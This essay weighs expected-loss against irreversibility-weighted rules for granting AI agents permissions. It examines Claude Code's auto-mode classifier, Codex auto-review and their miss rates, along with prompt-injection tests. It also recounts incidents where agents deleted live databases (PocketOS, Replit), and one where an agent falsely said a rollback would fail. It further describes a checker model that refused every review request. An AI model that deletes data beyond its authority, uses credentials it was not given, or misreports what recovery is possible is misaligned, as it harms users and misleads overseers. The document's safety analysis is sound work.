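# Expected loss or extra weight on irreversible harm: how to decide which permissions an AI agent gets

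## What it means to give an agent a permission, and the rules for deciding

An AI agent is a computer program in which an AI model decides what steps to take towards a goal and then takes them. Some steps only read information, but others delete files, spend money or publish text, and somebody has to give the agent permission before it can take those. The usual way to decide is to multiply the chance that an action goes wrong by the damage it would then do, and grant permission if the benefit is larger. This works well for most everyday decisions, but it is less clear that it works when the damage can't be undone, or when many copies of one agent can all go wrong at once.

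### Agents, tools and permissions

Anthropic's policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" while it works on a task. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs to ask a person something. In the post's example, an agent processes a batch of receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the expense in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may notice that it does not know the cap and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

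A language model by itself produces only text or similar output. To file an expense, it needs tools, which are services and applications, such as email, a calendar or the expense software, that other software operates at the model's request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, defines an agent as a language model combined with non-AI components in order to call and execute external tools. An agent therefore affects the outside world through tool calls, and a check can be placed at each call.

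A permission is an agent's right to take a type of action itself. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, defines the word more broadly, as the operational boundaries and access rights that an agent receives for carrying out its plans. A permission can be for one action or for all later actions of the same type. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs a project's tests in its manual mode, it shows the command and offers several answers. "Yes" covers this one run, while "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule in a settings file. According to Anthropic's documentation, that rule applies to future sessions in the same code repository, so a single answer can cover many later runs.

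### How people set permissions in practice

The main ways to control what an agent may do are allow lists, approval prompts, isolated environments and outright bans. OpenAI's network policy for its own use of Codex, its coding agent, uses three of them. The agent may contact destinations on an approved list, may not contact those the company has blocked, and must ask before contacting an unfamiliar one.

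Claude Code also sorts its rules into allow, ask and deny. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, and a broad ban overrides any narrower exception. The program enforces these rules and the model can't override them, so telling the model "never push code" affects what it tries to do but not what it is able to do. According to the documentation, the rules match the text of a command, so a ban on commands that begin with "git push" (which uploads code to a shared repository) doesn't block the same upload written in a slightly different form.

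Isolation limits what an agent can do regardless of how its instructions are worded. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes sandboxes on commercial platforms as isolated environments where a tool can run without affecting the broader system. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, the default sandbox lets Codex write only inside the current project folder and gives it no network access.

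An approval gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs, and the simplest kind is an approval prompt. Designers usually let agents read without one. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents can read logs and query documentation freely. By default, they need the user's confirmation to submit a computation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

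Human approval is an imperfect safeguard. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93 percent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they received more. The percentage alone proves little, since most of the requests may have been harmless. A study by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, provides stronger evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

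Partly for this reason, developers have started to use a second AI model to approve or deny an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent looked at the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in a similar mode by default.

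Sometimes a safe default, a less committing action that serves the same purpose, is a simpler answer than any gate. When Michael and Roesner tested the Claude chatbot with email set to "needs approval", Claude created a draft without asking them. They object, fairly, that nobody had told the user this could happen. But a person can still read a draft before it is sent.

### The expected-loss rule

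Someone still has to decide which actions go on which list. The expected-loss rule is the standard answer. Grant the permission if

*B* > *p* × *L*

where *B* is the benefit of one use of the permission, *p* is the probability that one use goes wrong, and *L* is the loss if it does. The product *p* × *L* is the expected loss. Where an action can go wrong in several ways, each has its own probability and its own loss, and the expected loss is the sum of the products. All the quantities have to refer to the same thing, here a single use, and to the same unit, here dollars. *B* is also a comparison: if a person would otherwise click "approve" each time, the benefit of a standing permission is the clicking and waiting it saves, and not the whole value of the task.

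Anthropic reasons this way about its own products. Anthropic's engineers split the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do, and set both against the cost of not deploying. The devices above fit into the formula accordingly. A prompt or a reviewing model lowers *p*, because it stops some bad actions before they run. A sandbox mostly lowers *L*, because it limits what a bad action can reach. (Some models split *p* further, into the chance of a failure and the chance that the failure gets through to cause harm.)

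American negligence law has a closely related rule. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while the employee who should have been watching it was ashore. Under the formula that Casebriefs reproduces, a party is liable if B is less than P times L. The letters are the same as in the rule for permissions, but B is the burden of taking precautions. The two formulas match if refusing a permission is treated as the precaution, because the burden of refusing is the benefit the agent would have brought.

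The quality of the result depends on how *L* is defined. A company that deploys an agent could pick a measure of loss that favours approval, for instance by leaving out harm to its customers. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to agents, therefore recommends declaring the loss and the decision rule before seeing any results, and naming the people a failure would affect.

### Irreversible actions and residual loss

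An action is irreversible if the people responsible cannot undo its effects at acceptable cost and in time. Deleting the visible object may leave those effects in place. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the example of a public message, which the agent can delete even though its readers still know what it said. The paper sets three requirements for restoring the earlier state exactly: a full record of that state must exist, whoever is acting must already have the authority to write it back without needing someone else to step in, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A deleted file with a complete backup can meet all three, but the public message fails the third even with a complete backup because people have read it.

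In practice, reversibility comes in degrees. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which deals with insuring agents, scores actions by how hard they are to undo: 0 for reading, 0.10 for writing to a file under version control (software that keeps earlier versions), 0.70 for deleting something that can be restored, and 0.80 for sending an email. Its authors chose these as starting values and tell users to change them where backups or approval steps make an action easier to undo.

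Residual loss is the damage that remains after every available recovery or compensation. If an agent orders $40,000 of the wrong parts and the supplier takes them back for $30,000, the residual loss is $10,000. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which might all have the same price but leave very different residual losses.

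*L* in the formula should mean residual loss, the damage that remains after recovery. The expected-loss rule then already treats irreversible actions more strictly, because less of their damage can be undone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) handles reversibility this way, as a recovery term inside severity. The rule is enough to justify much ordinary caution. OpenAI's documentation recommends letting Codex edit files and run commands in version-controlled folders, and starting it in read-only mode in other folders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) reserves default standing permissions for low-stakes, highly reversible tasks. Both recommendations follow from the lower *L* of reversible actions, so neither is evidence that irreversibility deserves extra weight.

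An irreversibility-weighted rule gives irreversible harm extra weight by setting a stricter standard for an action that cannot be undone than the action's expected loss alone would require. People disagree about whether anything justifies this extra weight when the expected loss already includes the residual loss.

### Two permissions with the same expected loss

For example, permission A might have a 1-in-100 chance per use of losing $1,000, while permission B has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance per use of losing $10 million. (The B in "permission B" is only a label and is unrelated to the benefit, *B*.) Both losses are residual, meaning what is left after all recovery.

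| | Permission A | Permission B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure, per use | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Residual loss from a failure | $1,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Expected loss, per use | $10 | $10 |
| Standard deviation of the loss, per use | about $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected number of failures in 10,000 uses | 100 | 0.01 |

Suppose each use saves $12 of someone's working time. Both permissions then yield an average gain of $2 per use, so the rule allows both and ranks them equally.

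Suppose a company uses each permission 10,000 times, and every failure is independent of the others. The time saved is worth $120,000 in either case. Under permission A, the company should expect about 100 failures and has about a 95% chance of losing between $80,000 and $120,000, so it almost always ends up ahead or close to even. Under permission B, about 99 in 100 such companies would keep the entire $120,000, and about one would lose $10 million. The average gain per company is $20,000 under both permissions, but no company using permission B would end up close to that average.

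A single number cannot show this difference. In an August 2025 Hoover Institution paper on quantitative risk analysis, Paté-Cornell describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes, which distinguishes the two permissions. The expected-loss rule uses only the mean of that distribution. This is often reasonable, and we can say fairly exactly when.

### Four conditions under which the rule works

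The rule works well when losses are small compared with what the decider owns, failures are largely independent, the probabilities are known, and waiting to learn more has no benefit.

It matters that each loss is small, because a company benefits from a good average only if it survives long enough. A company with $5 million cannot pay for one failure of permission B, so it would miss the gains from later uses. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, came close to this on 1 August 2012, when it deployed software with a configuration error that revived dormant code and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah (2026) note in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* that the firm had by then nearly exhausted its capital, and that another company later acquired it. Permission A poses no such threat to a company of any size, provided its failures come one at a time.

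That proviso requires failures to be independent. Correlated failures share a cause, so several agents tend to fail together. Mohammadi's example is a fleet of fifty purchasing agents, each with its own spending cap, all watching the same supplier. When a price alert arrives, every agent sensibly decides to buy at once. Each order is within its cap, but the company now holds a seven-figure position that no reviewer approved.

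Correlated failures can make permission A much like permission B. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each use permission A once. If their failures are independent, about ten copies fail and the company loses about $10,000. If the copies share a flaw that makes either all of them fail or none, the company has a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. Copies of one agent run on the same model and often read the same inputs, so somebody has to check whether their failures are independent.

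The probability of failure is harder to estimate for permission B than for permission A because B fails much less often. After 10,000 uses of permission A, a company has seen around 100 failures and can estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its true value. After 10,000 uses of permission B, it has very probably seen none. With no failures in 10,000 uses, the upper limit on the failure rate, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is 3 in 10,000. At $10 million per failure, that rate would mean an expected loss of $3,000 per use, three hundred times the figure in the table. Bringing the upper limit down to 1 in a million takes about three million uses without a failure. At 100 uses a day, that would take about eighty years, and any agent would change before then.

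*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that attackers work to make any historical estimate wrong. Shi and colleagues argue that an agent's risk cannot be quantified beforehand, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break a given rule. Their theorem rules out a perfect verifier for all agents, but we can still count how often one particular agent fails at one particular task. The theorem therefore matters much less for permission A than their wording suggests. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), risk assessors refuse to authorise behaviour they cannot characterise, and organisations usually respond by narrowing what the agent may do until an ordinary assessment can cover it.

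Finally, the formula leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete old customer records to save on storage. The rule compares deleting them today with keeping them. But deleting them next month would save almost as much, and by then the company may have learned that another department needs them. This omission hardly matters when an action is easy to reverse, because the company can act now and correct itself later. But taking an irreversible action now removes the chance to act on better information.

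The following cases test these conditions against actual products, accidents, models and rules. They cover the size of losses (the company databases that agents deleted in 2025 and 2026), independence (the purchasing fleet), unknown probabilities (Anthropic's suspension of live internet access) and the value of waiting (a classic problem about developing a wilderness valley).

### The rival rules

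Each alternative to the expected-loss rule repairs a different part of it:

- Expected utility counts a loss by how much it hurts the decider, so that losing nearly everything weighs more than its dollar amount.
- Option value charges an irreversible action for the later choices it closes off.
- A tail limit refuses a permission when bad outcomes are too large, measured either by value at risk (the loss exceeded only with a stated small probability) or by expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst stated share of outcomes).
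- A shared budget charges the residual losses of many agents to one account, and stops or escalates further actions when the account is full.
- A worst-case rule picks the option whose worst outcome, or worst plausible expected outcome, is least bad.
- A precautionary rule restricts an action that threatens serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved the harm likely.

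## Claude Code's automatic approvals: weighing wrongful blocks against missed dangers

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model answers most of the permission prompts that a person would otherwise answer. Anthropic calls this model a classifier because it sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked. A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, which usually wastes a little time. A false negative is a dangerous action that it allows, which might mean losing anything from a scratch file to a company's customer database. Anthropic has published rates for both errors, so we can apply the expected-loss rule using real numbers.

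### How auto mode decides

Auto mode runs each action through a fixed series of checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the design, and the current documentation lists the checks in the same order.

Claude Code checks the user's own allow, ask and deny rules first, and a matching rule normally decides what happens. But auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". Otherwise, the commands most capable of damage would never reach the classifier.

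Next, Claude Code allows read-only actions and nearly all edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits from review because users can inspect them afterwards through version control.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that are flagged.

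The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's explanations, because they could lead the classifier to approve a harmful action, and the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. Without those results, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

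### What it blocks, and what happens next

The classifier has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

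Several of the default rules refer to irreversible harm. Anthropic's documentation lists mass deletion of cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and force pushes, which overwrite a repository's shared history. The agent may still delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and tells the classifier what it finds. In the expected-loss rule, this check improves the estimate of the loss, *L*, while most of the other checks concern *p*.

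In March 2026 the default rules blocked pushes straight to a repository's main branch. By late November the rules allowed such pushes in the repository the agent was working in, unless the content broke another rule.

The session normally continues after a block. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. An unattended run has nobody to prompt, so in March Claude Code shut such a run down when it reached the limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Anthropic had described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, so unattended runs now have a weaker backstop.

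### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, and recommended running it in isolated environments. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that it became the default for new sessions on 14 August. The change covered individual subscribers and Team customers. Anthropic kept auto mode optional for larger organisations at first, to give their administrators time to review it.

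That exception didn't last long. Anthropic had released the version that makes auto mode the default on every plan by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described the modes in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. On 22 October the company announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week for individual and Team customers. According to the documentation as of late November, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Unattended runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law. Releasing a feature in stages like this can reveal its failures before they affect everybody.

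### The March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions, first with stage one alone and then with both stages.

| Test set | Error | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

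The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false positives but cannot reduce false negatives. On these figures, it released about 95 percent of the harmless actions that the first stage had stopped and about one in nine of the dangerous ones. When Anthropic's engineers examined the misses, they found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force push.

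The 17 percent figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to nine misses, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 30 percent. The stage-one figure of 6.6 percent is odd because it equals 3.4 of 52 cases, which could be an average over several runs but not the result of one. The 0.4 percent false positive rate is more precise because it comes from 10,000 calls. It corresponds to 40 calls, which puts the rate between about 0.3 and 0.5 percent.

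Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

### When the second stage is worth having

Let *d* be the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous, *L* the average cost of missing one, and *c* the average cost of blocking a harmless action. The expected cost of errors per action is then

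stage one alone: 0.066 × *d* × *L* + 0.085 × (1 − *d*) × *c*

both stages: 0.17 × *d* × *L* + 0.004 × (1 − *d*) × *c*

Adding the second stage raises the first term by 0.104*dL* and lowers the second by 0.081(1 − *d*)*c*. It pays only if the saving is larger than the added loss, which means that

*L* / *c* < 0.081(1 − *d*) / (0.104*d*)

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile only if a missed danger is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful block. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the limit is about 7,800 times.

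These limits are lower than they may look. Anthropic says a false positive leads to a single retry, which we might value at $1. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage would be worth using only if the average missed danger cost less than $780. Many dangerous actions cost less than that, but a few deleted databases would raise the average far above it.

The limit of 780 is also uncertain, because the 0.104 in the formula comes from only five or six extra misses in 52 cases. The limit could be anywhere from about 350 to 1,900 when allowing for chance in that number alone.

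A good argument against the stricter classifier is that *c* grows as wrongful blocks become more frequent. At a false positive rate of 8.5 percent, a session would use up its twenty blocks after about 235 reviewed actions, and the prompts to the user would return. At 0.4 percent, that would take about 5,000 actions. Users who see too many prompts stop reading them or turn the checks off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. If the stricter classifier drove more people to that mode, it could increase the total harm even though it misses fewer dangers. The right value of *c* is therefore probably well above the loss from a retry, though Anthropic's posts don't give values for *c*, *d* or *L*.

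### One cutoff can't suit both small and large losses

The formula treats all dangerous actions as one group with an average cost. A decision about a single action needs something finer. If *q* is the chance that this particular action is dangerous, blocking it has the lower expected cost when *q* × *L* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *c*, or when

*q* > *c* / (*L* + *c*)

If a wrongful block costs $1, an action under permission A, which can lose $1,000, should be blocked once its chance of being dangerous passes about 1 in 1,000. For permission B, which can lose $10 million, the cutoff is about 1 in 10 million. A classifier that used A's cutoff for both would approve actions under B that are far too risky, and one that used B's cutoff for both would block almost every use of A.

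The expected-loss rule calls for different cutoffs for permissions A and B, even with no extra weight on irreversible harm. The choice between one stage and two doesn't show this difference, because both permissions have an expected loss of $10 per use. If the classifier's error rates are also the same for both, the second stage is worth adding for either permission only if a wrongful block costs more than about $13. But it's doubtful that any classifier can distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 million from a risk of 1 in 100,000. For actions like those under permission B, the practical choices are a fixed ban, careful review by a person, or a sandbox that reduces the loss.

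### Hard denies

Auto mode has a fixed ban of this kind. Anthropic's configuration reference divides the classifier's rules into four levels. "Hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user has said. "Soft deny" rules also block, but an exception on the allow list or a user's request for that exact action can override them. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't because it isn't specific enough.

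By default, the hard-deny list holds one rule, against data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The classifier doesn't weigh benefit against loss for this category. A user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

The ban on sending secrets outside the company looks like an irreversibility-weighted rule, since nobody can take back a secret that an outsider has read. But an ordinary expected-loss argument could also support it. The classifier's typical mistake is to see consent where there is none, and a rule that ignores consent prevents that mistake. If users rarely need an agent to send secrets outside the company, the ban does little harm. Irreversibility also can't be the whole explanation, because force pushes and the permanent destruction of files are only soft denies.

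A hard deny allows no exceptions, but it works only if the classifier recognises the action. In the March test, the classifier missed 5.7 percent of the synthetic attempts to leak data. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule that the program applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

Some customers have added their own limits on actions that are hard to undo. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, ban recursive deletes (commands that delete a folder and everything in it). The platform engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages.

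### How well people do the same job

Whether 17 percent is an acceptable miss rate depends on what the classifier replaces. By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This suggests that users are still willing to say no despite approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for fading attention to routine prompts.

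Anthropic tested it directly. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.)

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed about the same.

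Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so a second check adds little when the person doing it has stopped reading.

The study is good evidence about people who click through prompts, but it probably makes human review look worse than it is when something is at stake. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad approval. The comparison also leaves out false positives, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that usually has trouble judging whether the user consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

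Inattentive people are in one way safer than a classifier with the same miss rate, because different people tend to miss different things, while a blind spot in the classifier can let the same bad command through for every user at once.

### Serious harm in real sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also studied actual use. Its researchers took sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

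"Serious" here means at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 is a fully reversible action on the user's own machine, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is harm to production systems, such as deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The scale combines the size of a harm with its irreversibility. Deleting a million rows that a backup restores within the hour and permanently losing ten rows could both score 7, although the lasting losses are very different. So we can't tell from the result whether auto mode is better at preventing irreversible harm in particular or only large harm in general.

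A more serious weakness of the comparison is that users chose their own mode, and many may choose manual approval because the work is risky. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a software company, who switches from auto mode to checking each tool call by hand whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm. The gap between 6.3 and 2.4 percent is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the study of testers is stronger evidence because it compared both gates on the same commands.

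### When the user's request leaves the limits open

The worst figures for auto mode come from outside Anthropic. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks in software operations, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling jobs. Each task had a clear goal, but the request didn't fully specify which objects the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the resulting actions that went beyond what was authorised (confidence interval 74 to 87 percent).

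Part of the problem was that auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 37 percent of all the actions that changed something. When an expected command wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying file instead. But the classifier also did badly on the 160 actions that it did review, missing 70 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocking 32 percent of the authorised ones. It blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

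Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17 percent, and they are right. Anthropic's cases were real actions somebody had noticed and objected to. Their 128 tasks put permitted and forbidden targets side by side and left out the information needed to tell them apart. Neither number is the miss rate an ordinary user should expect, so it would be a mistake to use the 81 percent as that rate in the formula above.

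The classifier did respond somewhat to the stakes. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives false positive rates of 9 percent in low-risk environments and 35 percent in high-risk ones. The expected-loss rule would move the cutoff in the same direction, but moving it doesn't help much if the classifier can't tell which actions are authorised.

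In a later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the checker in Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent, missed 28 of 35. The Claude Code figure is very uncertain, because the checker missed 10 and then 16 when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions twice more.

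For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the rule the action broke. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permitted the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this restriction, and the checker approved the deletion of a colleague's files. When the researchers added the restriction to the request, the checker blocked the same action.

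Across all the recorded actions, adding one sentence about the permitted scope cut Claude Code's misses from 67 to 8 percent and its false positives from 42 to 2 percent. A stricter cutoff would have reduced misses but increased false positives. The researchers also reran all 128 tasks on each product with the added sentence, and no agent proposed an unauthorised action in any of the 384 runs. However, they took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users will write instructions that are less complete and sometimes wrong.

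Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing information. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, the new model refused to answer any second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses therefore fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but wrongful blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

### How Codex handles approvals

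OpenAI's Codex has a more cautious default. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") recommends that for most tasks the agent ask a person before leaving its sandbox. Users can instead choose Auto-review, which sends those requests to the reviewing agent, or full access, which requires no approval. Desktop users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it, whereas new Claude Code sessions normally start in auto mode.

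The two automatic reviewers also use different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer reads the results of tool calls and can run its own read-only checks, so it could look up who owns a job before the agent cancels it. Hostile text could reach the reviewer this way, a risk that Anthropic's design avoids. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

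Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. The implied miss rate of about 10 percent isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, which comes from real cases.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tested both products on the same 72 attacks that used hidden instructions, running each attack ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference seems to come from the models rather than the approval modes, since only 0.09 percent succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off. The approval mode mattered much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, as 19 percent of the attacks succeeded when it had full access.

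The Codex reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the scope spelled out, it gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 approvals, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited in scope or small. This applies expected-loss reasoning to actions the user had already ruled out, as when the user has told the agent to leave a colleague's files alone, even though they may be easy to restore.

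## Deleted company databases, 2025 to 2026: losses too large to average out

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database. The founder believed three months of his customers' records were gone until the hosting company restored them two days later. Losses like this are rare, but one can close a small firm, which then has no later gains to make up for it.

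### What happened at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

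To do that, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and the volume was gone nine seconds later because Railway's system did not require confirmation.

The volume held the live database. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the command deleted those too, and the latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could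 recover the data.

Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Crane and Railway's chief executive getting in touch. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) calls the recovery "apparently" full, and Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), says the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard, and Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. Accounts that rely only on Crane's first post overstate the permanent loss.

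The two companies still disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens. Crane says they can't limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offers narrower tokens, including some for a single project or environment, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented this deletion. But if Crane needed to manage the domains of live services, a token for the production environment might still have allowed the volume to be deleted, because none of the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation.

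When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The rules did exist, but only as instructions to the model. Neither the token nor Railway's system enforced them.

Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to commands sent by programs, which used to take effect at once. People using its dashboard already had 48 hours to undo a deletion. The delay costs little more than two days of storage, so the expected-loss rule justifies it without any extra weight on irreversible harm.

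### Replit, a personal website and a television series

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a platform where users build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's post saying that the rollback did work, and The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes. Lemkin believed the agent at first, and if he had never tried the rollback, he would have lost recoverable data.

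A year later, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to a website's live database. SecurityLab's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") relays the developer's account from Reddit. The agent ran a database tool that empties and refills a scratch database, but gave it the address of the live one, and the tool reset all 22 tables. The site was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the data, partly from backups, but had to rebuild the site and fill it again.

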